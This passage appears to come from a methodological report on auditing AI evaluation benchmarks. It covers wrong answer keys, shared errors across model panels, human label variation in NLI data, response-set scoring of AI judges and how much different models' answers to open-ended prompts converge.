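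Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel left the ranking almost unchanged, but the other 113 models could still have the same bias. Land and Bikel read every item above a higher threshold, except those in one expert-written science test. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many real failures but sometimes backed the key when the choice was a matter of taste. They accept that response data can't be used to distinguish a wrong key from a tempting wrong answer that fools the strong models, and they treat the ranking as a queue for review.

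Human review may not fully solve this either. Every text-writing model had rejected the key on 27 of the items set aside in the second step. Land and Bikel inspected these by hand and judged that 22 had a wrong key and 5 had no single best answer, which leaves no shared errors. But 15 of the 22 come from a part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether judges prefer style to substance. That part pairs a short response, which is the key, with a detailed one that is meant to contain planted factual errors.

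The short response was often useless, such as a single sentence with no code in reply to a request for a Java program. A less clear case is a question about why time seems to slow down in danger. The short response lists six factors. The long one explains each factor, but one heading says "reduced awareness" instead of "heightened". Every model and the auditors preferred the long response. They may be right, but a shared bias toward length could produce the same agreement.

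A small check in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. The researchers ran seven models on 2,198 multiple-choice questions and flagged 140, mostly because the models disagreed with the answer key. Of these, 66 came from a medical test on which the models averaged 49%, and only one came from an equally large medical test on which they averaged 95%. Gaps in the models' knowledge would produce this pattern, but errors in the key could also contribute, because hard questions are harder to key correctly.

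They then checked three questions from the graduate-level science test GPQA by hand. One had a wrong key, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong option twice. All seven models had agreed against the key only on the first, so the check is far too small to show how often the key is wrong in such cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that such agreement is a reason to review the key but not evidence that it is wrong. This is a sound rule for when to change a key, but it goes a little too far in saying that the agreement is not evidence, since models are more likely to agree against a key when it is wrong than when it is right.

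Shared errors are easiest to confirm when anyone can check the answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Models from several companies fail some of these, and the mistakes are clearly in the models' answers rather than the answer key.

### Matching a wrong key as a sign of memorisation

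Confirmed errors in the key can help show whether an evaluator has seen it. The correct answer to the question about Marin and Nancy's apples is 240, so an evaluator that gives the key's answer of 150 has either guessed, made the same unusual mistake as the question's author, or seen the key. Examiners who look for copying rely on shared wrong answers for the same reason.

Reward models score responses, and their scores are used to train other models. Land and Bikel found that, on the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. Most of these items offer two responses, so guessing would match the key a little under half the time.

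The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check because the developers have not released the training data. The developers may also have tuned the model, directly or indirectly, to do well on those benchmarks, or it may have learned the same rule of thumb that produced the errors in the answer keys.

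A tester can run the same check on a panel by keeping a list of confirmed wrong keys and counting how often each evaluator matches them. The list should exclude keys that result from an easy mistake, because an evaluator could make the same mistake without having seen the key.

### A procedure for reviewing the key

The audits suggest the following steps:

1. Rule out marking errors by checking whether the panel's answer and the key are the same answer in different forms.
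2. Flag every item on which most of the panel gives the same answer and the key has another. Fix the threshold before looking at the results.
3. Mix the flagged items with a random sample of unflagged ones, so that experts can't infer from an item's presence that something is wrong with it.
4. Give each item to two experts in the subject, without the key or the models' answers. Ask them to solve it, list every answer they would accept, and note any missing information.
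5. Show them the key and the panel's answer, without saying which is which, and ask whether either changes their mind. A third expert settles disagreements.
6. Classify the item as having a wrong key, having no single answer, showing a shared error, or unresolved.

The second expert is worth having because experts make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their labels with an earlier expert review of the same questions and found one where the expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Distinguishing an ambiguous item from a careless reading usually takes more than two annotators.

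Suppose a tester flags 60 of 1,000 items. The experts find that 40 of these have wrong keys, 10 are ambiguous and 10 are shared errors. If the tester had simply trusted the key, they would have counted 60 shared errors, six times the number the experts confirmed.

The tester also has the experts check 100 of the 940 unflagged items, and they find 2 more wrong keys. At that rate, about 19 of the 940 keys are wrong (0.02 × 940 = 18.8). The flags therefore caught only about two thirds of the wrong keys, 40 out of an estimated 59.

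If the panel matched the key on those 19 items, the panel was wrong on them too. They are then also shared errors, nearly twice as many as the 10 the experts found among the flagged items. Some may be memorised answers. Reviewing the flagged items would not have revealed any of these 19 errors.

The estimate of 19 is rough because it rests on only two wrong keys, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 66. If experts checked 400 unflagged items and found 8 wrong keys, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to roughly 8 to 37. A tester who cares about hidden shared errors should therefore spend much of the experts' time on unflagged items.

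The tester should then correct the wrong keys and move the ambiguous items to a set that accepts several answers. The 10 items that revealed shared errors should stay in the test with their keys unchanged. Deleting all 60 flagged items as noise would remove every item known to expose a blind spot.

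## Using human disagreement to tell ambiguous items from mislabelled ones

Before accepting several answers to an item, a tester needs to establish that more than one is defensible. An annotator who gives an unusual answer may have found a second reading or may have misread the question, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Much of the research on this problem uses natural language inference (NLI), a standard task in which the annotator reads sentence A, assumes it is true, and decides whether sentence B must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

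In one item, A describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and B is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Of 100 annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Someone gliding under an open parachute is presumably coming down safely, which supports entailment. But A doesn't mention any danger, which supports neutral.

A natural language inference (NLI) item is ambiguous when careful readers can disagree about whether sentence A settles if sentence B is true. The label "neutral" does not mean that an item is ambiguous. If A says only that a woman is on a beach and B says she has brown hair, neutral is the right answer.

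### How researchers came to see disagreement as information

Dataset makers used to collect a few labels per item, keep the majority label and treat the rest as noise. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether noise adequately explained the disagreement. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable raters and unusable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

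For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which represents one true answer plus noise. The other could have several peaks. The extra peaks generally helped to predict the ten remaining ratings, which they wouldn't have done if they were accidents of the sample. On 20% of pairs, a second peak had more than a fifth of the weight. For one such pair, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single peak, so the old assumption of one true answer plus noise was right for them.

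Missing context didn't explain the splits either. In a separate experiment, raters compared single words, then sentences, then a sentence with a paragraph, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Fatigue from reading long paragraphs could account for some of the rise, but it should scatter the ratings rather than divide them into separate groups, and the evidence for separate peaks was stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words. Adding context is therefore not a dependable way to fix an ambiguous item.

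A split that persists as ratings are added can't be due to random slips, but it could still be due to a common mistake. If 30% of readers overlook the same "not", a second peak will appear in every new sample.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Kohli tested the nine-judge panel on the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI. About two thirds of the items came from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and Nie and colleagues chose them because only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These rates would be much lower for NLI items in general.

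Five labels can be too few to tell an ambiguous item from a mislabelled one. The parachute item's original annotators split three to two for entailment, as did those of an item that pairs a woman wearing headphones on a bench with the claim that she is listening to music. With 100 annotators, the parachute item split evenly, but the headphones item went 93 to 7 for neutral, against its official label of entailment.

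When items are expected to divide annotators, agreement can't be used to check whether the annotators are careful, so Nie and colleagues mixed in easy items on which more than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked anyone who got too many of these wrong. They then gave 200 items from each of the dataset's three parts to a separate group of 100 people. The two groups' label distributions were 0.04 to 0.07 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical, while the best language models of the time were at least 0.2 from the human distribution. Even so, the two groups had different majority labels on 14% of the MNLI items. When opinion is almost evenly split, the majority label depends partly on chance, even with 100 annotators.

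The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least, and most of their shared errors were on low-agreement items. So when every evaluator on a panel contradicts the official answer to a low-agreement item, they may all have chosen the other defensible answer.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, coined the term "human label variation". Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. In one of Plank's examples, one person asks whether everything is OK and another replies "I'm just mad at my agent", which could be read as a yes or a no. Plank urged dataset makers to publish every annotator's labels instead of only the majority label, and noted that researchers had largely neglected the problem of separating variation from error.

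### How VariErr separates the two

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, took on that problem with 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI. Their four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the study's first author. The procedure had three steps:

1. Each annotator gives every item one or more labels and writes a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.
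2. At least a month later, the same four people see all the pairs without names, including their own. They judge whether each explanation makes sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". This produced 7,732 judgements.
3. A label is an error if none of the people who chose it approves their own explanation for it in the second round. If at least one of them does, the label stands.

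In one item, A says a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and B says preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Explanation, in brief | Author's later verdict | Other annotators who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A piece costs 5 dollars | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | A says only how low the price may be | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | A gives no maximum | Yes | 3 of 3 |
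| Contradiction | A says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |

Four annotators had used all three labels between them, so the item looks very ambiguous from the labels alone, but under the rule only the neutral label remains.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report results under a peer rule, which keeps an explanation if at least two of the other three annotators approve it. Two of them approved the explanation for contradiction, so under this rule the item has two answers. Whether it counts as ambiguous therefore depends on the rule used.

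Authors are good at catching their own slips because they know what they meant, but an author who misreads a sentence twice will approve the mistake. Peers can catch that mistake, though they may also reject a legitimate reading that hadn't occurred to them. A tester who wants safely ambiguous items should require each to have at least two labels that pass both rules.

The 500 items started with 878 distinct labels, or 1.76 per item. Annotators' verdicts on their own labels removed 129 as errors, leaving 1.50 per item, and the peer rule left 1.28. Much of the apparent variation was error, but some remained after both checks.

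People seldom withdrew a neutral label. They failed to approve about 6% of their own explanations for neutral, compared with 16% for entailment and 18% for contradiction. Neutral is easy to defend because the premise nearly always leaves something out. The peer rule removed 12% of the neutral explanations, so a tester should be more suspicious of a second reading that amounts to "we can't be sure".

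Weber-Genzel and colleagues also compared ways of predicting which labels were errors. They ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious and counted the errors in the top 100. A random ranking would find about 15. Ranking labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen them found 35, and ranking them by how few approvals they had from the other VariErr annotators found 47. The comparison somewhat favours the VariErr annotators, because they had worked from the same instructions as the annotators who assigned the labels, whose verdicts defined the errors.

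Collecting explanations isn't necessarily slower than collecting many labels. The four VariErr annotators each spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or 20 minutes of combined work per item. Collecting a hundred ChaosNLI labels for an MNLI item takes about 22 minutes of combined work, at the median of 13 seconds per label.

### Items that are both ambiguous and mislabelled

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the VariErr data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and reported that ambiguous items were roughly nine times more likely to be mislabelled. That figure is an odds ratio (9.05), which overstates the ratio of probabilities when errors are common. Their model implies an error rate of about 6% on a typical unambiguous item and 35% on an ambiguous one, about six times as high.

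Even this difference follows largely from the definitions. Chew and colleagues call an item ambiguous if annotators approved explanations for more than one label, and they count an answer as an error if it differs from the label with the most approvals. Suppose two annotators choose entailment, two choose neutral, and all four approve every explanation. The item is ambiguous, and half the answers count as errors whichever label becomes the official one, even though nobody has made a mistake.

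They score each answer a second time, taking the explanation into account. This time, an answer that differs from the official label counts as an error only if its explanation *does* make sense, which again counts legitimate variation as error.

The result reverses when an error is defined as annotators rejecting their own explanation, with the odds of an error about a third lower on ambiguous items (odds ratio 0.68). This too follows partly from the definitions, because a label that its annotator has withdrawn is less likely to make the item count as ambiguous. Chew and colleagues say that their measure of ambiguity is descriptive and doesn't show that ambiguity causes errors.

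So the figure of nine is weak evidence that ambiguity makes people careless, but it is still a good reason not to sort items as either ambiguous or mislabelled. An item can have two good answers and one bad one, so the tester should classify each label separately. If entailment and neutral are both defensible and the whole panel answers "contradiction", the panel may well share an error. A tester who had discarded the item as ambiguous, or accepted any answer to it, would miss this.

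### Choosing the same label for different reasons

Annotators can also choose the same label for different reasons, which researchers call within-label variation. AI evaluators can likewise reach the same verdict by different reasoning.

*LiTEx* (2025) sorts such explanations into eight categories. Six cover reasoning from the text, such as noticing that two words mean the same thing or that B adds something A never mentions. The other two cover reasoning from knowledge of the world. For example, two annotators pointed to the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

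A trained annotator applied the scheme to 3,108 explanations of 1,002 items. Each item had at least three explanations, all supporting the same label. On 61% of the items, the explanations fell into more than one category. The share was highest for entailment, at 78%, and lowest for neutral, at 48%. But people wrote the explanations after the label had been fixed, so the explanations show how people can justify an answer and may not show how they reached it.

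Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the scheme to explanations people wrote while choosing their labels. They followed four annotators in VariErr and four in LiveNLI, which has 122 items with at least ten annotators each. When all four VariErr annotators chose the same label, a pair of them gave the same kind of reason 76% of the time, compared with 56% when the labels split two against two. In LiveNLI the figures were 62% and 60%, so agreement on the label was almost no guide to agreement on the reasoning. In both datasets, people who gave the same kind of reason were more likely to share a label than people who shared a label were to give the same kind of reason.

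In one LiveNLI item, A describes an author who starts with some hunches about how agencies go wrong and considers what evidence would support or contradict them. B says the hunches were unrealistic. Three of the four annotators chose contradiction. Two of them argued that the hunches were probably realistic, either because the author had evidence for them or because people who write about a topic usually know something about it. The third wrote only that A didn't say the hunches were unrealistic, which is a reason to choose neutral. The fourth annotator gave much the same reason and chose neutral. The reasons were therefore evenly divided between contradiction and neutral, even though three of the four labels were contradiction.

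### Whether models can predict where people will split

If models could predict the spread of human labels, testers could find ambiguous items without recruiting so many people, but so far models do this poorly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models of several sizes to predict how annotators had divided over hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Some models had been trained to reason on problems with one checkable answer, and others were ordinary chat models built on the same base. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models predicted better in only 18% of comparisons. Training that rewards a single right answer may make a model more likely to miss other answers that people give.

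In 98% of comparisons on the same items, asking a model what share of annotators would say yes worked better than sampling ten answers and counting them. A tester therefore shouldn't take ten identical answers from an evaluator as a sign that the item is unambiguous.

These models date from early 2025, but later work has similar findings. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) covers 210 everyday inferences with at least 25 human ratings each. The reasoning models tested did not match the human distributions and varied less than people did. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), an AI judge predicted the label distributions in ChaosNLI. Its error was three times what the limited number of human labels alone would cause, yet its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. Each prediction was about as informative as five human labels,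 which were too few to distinguish the parachute item from the headphones item.

Disagreement *between* models is a more promising signal. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models labelled texts that human coders had also labelled. The models disagreed with the humans, and with each other, mostly on the texts that divided the humans. Testers can therefore use disagreement among models to choose which items to show to people. Unanimity among models is no evidence that an item has only one answer, because they can share a default reading.

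### Practical rules

How many annotators an item needs depends on what the tester wants to know. If 20% of people hold a second reading, five annotators will miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), while twenty will miss it about 1% of the time. Estimating the share who hold it to within ten percentage points takes up to about 100 annotators. For most probes, the tester only needs to know that a second reading exists, so a sensible design is about twenty quick labels followed by four trained people who give reasons.

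The tester should collect annotators' reasons along with their labels, since people asked for reasons later may invent them. After a few weeks, annotators should review their labels alongside everyone's explanations, shuffled and with names removed. Without this second round, VariErr would have kept 129 labels that none of the annotators who chose them still defended.

Sometimes annotators split because the instructions are poor. In an early definition of the NLI task, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski quote, the test is whether a reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true", while in ChaosNLI's instructions it is whether the hypothesis is "definitely correct". Suppose the premise is that a woman is wearing headphones and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The hypothesis is most likely true, but not definitely. Annotators who apply different standards of certainty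 will split on this item even though they all understand both sentences the same way.

Disagreement probably comes from unclear instructions if annotators' explanations differ over what a label means rather than what the sentence means, or if the same annotators take the same side on item after item. The tester should then state the standard explicitly and give the items to new annotators. If the split on an item disappears, that item was never ambiguous and shouldn't be used as a probe for ambiguity.

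### When people share the mistake

All these methods use human judgement as the reference, but people share blind spots too. If nearly everyone misread one of the easy items in ChaosNLI's quality checks, the misreading became the "correct" label, and a careful annotator who disagreed was marked wrong. VariErr's four annotators had similar training, so an error that all of them found convincing would pass both rounds.

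Chew and colleagues found that some pairs of VariErr annotators approved each other's explanations more often than their general leniency would predict. These pairs may have shared a legitimate way of reading or, as Chew and colleagues point out, a heuristic such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences. Language models learn from human writing and may pick up the same heuristics, in which case people and AI evaluators would agree for the same bad reason.

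Human agreement therefore serves as a reference but doesn't prove that an answer is correct. If a calculation or an authoritative record can settle the answer, the tester should use it regardless of how many annotators agree. Otherwise, it helps to use annotators with different training, who are less likely to share a mistake. The tester can also give annotators the same edit that exposes heuristics in evaluators. If A is changed to say that preprints cost at most 6 cents, B becomes false, and annotators who understood the original item should switch from neutral to contradiction.

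## Writing and scoring items with several defensible answers

Five evaluators must name the month in an invoice date, 03/04/2026, and all five answer "March". Both "March" and "April" are defensible, because Americans usually write the month first and the British write the day first.

All five answers are correct, but that doesn't explain why they match, since "April" would have been correct too. If each evaluator had chosen by coin toss, all five would have matched one time in 16, so a single item like this is only weak evidence that something other than chance led them to the same answer. With six unrelated two-answer items, coin tosses would produce unanimous answers on all six only about once in 17 million attempts.

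The most likely cause here is a convention, as the evaluators may have learned mostly from American text. They may also share a preference, such as for the first option listed. Or the item may support "March" more strongly, perhaps because the invoice is in dollars. In that case the evaluators used evidence the author missed, and the item doesn't have two equally good answers.

Small edits help separate these explanations. If the tester reverses the order of the options, evaluators that favour the first one should switch to "April". Replacing the dollars with an unspecified currency removes the clue. If all five still answer "March" after both edits, a convention is the best remaining explanation.

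Whichever explanation is correct, the match shows at most that the evaluators share a disposition to settle open questions the same way. It doesn't show that they would make the same errors on items with one right answer.

### Four ways to leave the answer open

| Method | Item | Accepted answers and reasons | Wrong on any reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a needed premise | Tom and Ben are both older than Ana. Name someone who could be the oldest of the three. | Tom, who may be older than Ben; Ben, who may be older than Tom | Ana |
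| Leave a term with two readings | An exercise class runs biweekly. How many classes are there in four weeks? | 2, if "biweekly" means every two weeks; 8, if it means twice a week | 4 |
| Set requirements that several answers satisfy | Name a prime number between 10 and 20. | 11, 13, 17 and 19, each divisible only by 1 and itself | 15 |
| Apply a rule to a case it doesn't settle | The marking rule is "deduct one mark for a factual error". A student writes that Mount Everest, which is 8,849 metres high, is "about 9,000 metres" high. How many marks should the student lose? | 0, because "about" allows rounding; 1, because the figure is 151 metres too high | 2 |

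An item's author should write down the accepted answers and the reasons for them before any evaluator sees the item. Each item should also have an answer that is wrong on any reading, so that the item can still expose a shared error.

Background knowledge can easily make one answer more defensible than another. If the second item were about a magazine, "2" would have better support than "8", because few magazines come out twice a week. An exercise class could plausibly run on either schedule.

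The prime-number item is the safest of the four, since a program can check that the list of accepted answers is complete. The marking item is the riskiest, because a strict marker might insist that 0 is wrong. Before using such an item, the tester should have trained annotators confirm that both answers are defensible.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no clear definition. An author who also wants a single-answer version of an item can use this distinction to decide what to add. For the ambiguous exercise class item, the author can add that the class meets 26 times a year, which makes the answer 2. The marking rule item is vague and needs a definition, such as "a figure within 2% of the true value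 is not an error", which makes the answer 0.

### Asking for one answer or for all of them

Under forced choice, an evaluator that accepts both March and April has to pick one, and the tester never learns that it accepted the other. The tester can instead ask for a response set, meaning every answer the evaluator considers defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how much the response format matters when a developer picks an AI judge by its agreement with human raters.

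Suppose 100 people have to say whether a comment is toxic, and 60 answer yes and 40 no. It may be that 60 of them accept only yes and 40 accept only no. Or 30 may accept only yes, 10 only no, and the other 60 both, splitting evenly when they have to choose. The votes are the same in both cases, but "yes" is acceptable to 60 people in the first and 90 in the second.

Collecting more votes wouldn't help. The vote gives one number, the share who chose yes, but it takes two numbers to describe the distribution of the three possible response sets (yes, no, or both). Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning it has an option for every possible response set. For the toxicity question, it would be enough to add a third option, to be chosen whenever yes and no are both reasonable.

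The lost information can reverse a ranking of judges. Take the scenario in which 90 people accept yes and 70 accept no, and compare two judges:

- Judge A accepts only yes.
- Judge B accepts both answers, but says no when forced to choose.

On the forced question, only A matches the human majority. On response sets, B is much closer to the human responses, because A rejects an answer that 70 people in 100 accept. Guerdan and colleagues measure this distance by summing the squared differences across options. The distance is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.7)² = 0.50 for A and (1 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.7)² = 0.10 for B.

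Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The judges that ranked highest under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. In the toxicity task of an earlier draft, which covered eight models, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but seventh by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice, but its decisions about which comments to filter out matched people's decisions 30% less well than Mistral Small's did.

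These rankings depend on an assumption about how often human raters who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets using a range of values for that rate. The 31% therefore shows how badly forced choice can mislead a developer, but it isn't an estimate of the typical effect.

They could measure the models' response sets directly. When a judge said that a summary was not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the judge. So two judges on a panel can give the same forced-choice answer while having different response sets, or give different forced-choice answers while having the same response set.

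Asking for response sets also changes what counts as a mistake. If five evaluators must choose one answer about the exercise class and all choose 2, nobody has made an error. If the tester asks for every defensible answer and all five list only 2, they share the error of omitting 8, provided that 8 is defensible.

The tester can score each response set by counting the accepted answers it leaves out and the wrong answers it includes. Both counts are necessary because an evaluator that lists every option never leaves out an accepted answer. The test also needs control items with a single clear answer for the same reason. Response sets take human raters more effort than forced choices, but raters don't need to give them for every item. In the experiments, 100 pairs of ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set, were enough to correct the remaining forced choices almost as well as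 full response sets would have.

### Rules that leave a case open

AI developers write specifications, which are documents that set out how their models should behave. The principles in them can conflict, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, produced such conflicts on a large scale:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use.
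2. Three models wrote user requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.
3. The models also wrote versions in which the user clearly leans towards one value, since these are harder to answer. This left more than 410,000 usable requests.
4. Twelve models answered, and a classifier scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. A wide spread of scores marked a request as one that divides models.

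Zhang and colleagues then gave three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the full text of OpenAI's 2025 specification and asked whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI models complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers, with an average of 72%. Claude flagged 48% of the answers as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36% each. Judges that flagged answers at random at those rates would agree about 52% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, which means that the observed agreement was about 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

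In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 judged that the answer complied with the specification because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude judged that it didn't because deliberately leaving out established theories made the curriculum unreliable. The specification's wording on factual accuracy supports either reading. In another case, about how banks assess loans, Claude passed an answer that o3 failed for lacking a disclaimer, so Claude was not always the stricter judge.

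These judges don't always agree on one reading when a rule is unclear, so unanimity on such a case would need explaining. Their agreement on open cases is probably lower than 72%, because some of the 5,000 answers must have been easy to judge.

Models can also be unanimous where principles conflict. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a breach, because the specification included instructions to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. But it also included instructions to be factually accurate, which is a good reason to refuse. OpenAI trained all these models to follow the same specification, so their agreement shows how that training settles the conflict, not that they misread the specification.

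### Choosing a null for open-ended prompts

A coin toss is a reasonable null model for a prompt with two equally good answers, but many prompts have thousands. Researchers disagree about how similar independent answers to such prompts should be, and the choice of null model has a large effect on the conclusion.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to 25 models, 50 times each. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared the embeddings on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired responses scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some responses matched word for word. For example, two versions of the Qwen model produced the same nine-word motto for a social media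 page about success.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs of responses are far too easy a comparison. One response may introduce a new religion while the other explains what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request would be more alike than that, whether models or people wrote them.

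Their null pairs responses to the same request that differ only in their idea, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. They identified different ideas in Jiang and colleagues' data in two ways, by clustering the embeddings for 50 prompts and by having Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each response for 15 prompts.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
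|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, same model, any ideas | not reported | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't establish that two responses share an idea. But the 61% that Jiang and colleagues found is two to three times the figure expected under the stricter null. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a real effect remains.

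However, the 61% describes one model's repeated answers, so it is weak evidence of whether *different* models converge, which is what matters for a panel. The averages between models allow a rough comparison. The least similar pairs average 0.71, about level with the null's medians of 0.70 and 0.72, and the most similar average 0.82, about 0.1 above them. This comparison mixes averages with medians and covers different sets of models and prompts, but it suggests that the excess similarity between models is modest and varies a good deal from pair to pair.

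Another of Jiang and colleagues' measures had no null at all. They took the 50 most similar responses to each prompt, found that about eight different models had written them, and interpreted this as strong convergence. If no two models' responses overlapped, the count would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the responses gave no clue to which model wrote them. Eight is between the two, but nobody has worked out what count to expect from models that answer the same prompt with varied ideas.

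### Why "river" is not enough

Counting ideas avoids the problem of choosing a similarity threshold. Jiang and colleagues described responses to a request for a metaphor about time as two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses from 15 mostly newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each compared time to, with some responses offering several metaphors. "River" appeared in 80.5% of them and "weaver" in 13.6%. Of 2,150 responses from Jiang and colleagues, 90.2% included "river" and 3.3% included weaving.

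So the two-cluster description was wrong, but mostly because one idea dominated even more than the description implied. Time was also a favourable example for Jiang and colleagues, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Neither study shows that models' answers are more uniform than people's. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often as models do. Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings of the models' answers, but no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Anyone who wants a matched human baseline now needs to check that people wrote the answers.

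Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, made the comparison on other prompts, using an existing collection of answers from volunteers. On 390 prompts in 13 languages, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque.

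This is some evidence that models converge more than people do, but the gap of 0.09 may not come entirely from the ideas in the answers. Most prompts had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were roughly four times as long. Davey and colleagues cut all the answers to 500 characters and found that repeated answers from the same model were still much more alike than answers from different people. They didn't report that check for answers from different models.

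The wording of the prompt also affects how often models give the same idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of the responses that Claude could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, although Claude could classify fewer of them. A tester should therefore try several wordings before concluding that a panel has a fixed preference, and should count ideas instead of relying on a similarity score. Where genuine human answers exist, the tester should compare how often people and the panel choose the panel's most common idea.

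### From a shared disposition to a shared error

A default reading that is harmless on an open item can cause errors on other items. Suppose the tester adds to the invoice item that the sender is a firm in Leeds that writes every date with the day first. "April" is now the only right answer. Evaluators that switch from "March" to "April" share a default reading but abandon it when the facts require. Those that still answer "March" share an error, and their answers to the open version suggest that it came from the default reading.

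Developers train new models on evaluators' scores, so if several reward models share an arbitrary preference between equally good answers, new models could learn that preference too, even if it causes no errors. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores correlated less strongly with human ratings among answers that people considered about equally good, partly because correlations usually shrink when the range of quality narrows.

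Many shared dispositions probably have no connection to errors. Five evaluators might all name 17 as their prime between 10 and 20 and still make unrelated mistakes in arithmetic. To learn whether agreement on open items predicts shared errors, the tester needs to give the same evaluators both open items and items with a checked answer key. For each pair of evaluators, the tester then records two figures:

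- how often the two choose the same accepted answer on open items
- how often they choose the same wrong option on keyed items that both get wrong

If pairs with a high first figure also tend to have a high second one, open items can help find evaluators that are likely to share errors. The tester should compare pairs of similar accuracy, since Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both err. The comparison also needs a fairly large panel. Ten evaluators form 45 pairs, but each evaluator belongs to nine of them, so one unusual model could create or hide the pattern. Repeating the comparison with each evaluator left out in turn would reveal this.

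## Telling sensitivity to ambiguity from blanket hedging

Suppose a tester writes 50 ambiguous items and asks each evaluator whether each item has one answer or several. Two evaluators that reply "it depends" to everything get full marks and agree on all 50. Neither has detected any ambiguity, since both would give the same reply about the capital of France. The tester can't distinguish this blanket hedging from careful reading without adding some items that have one clear answer.

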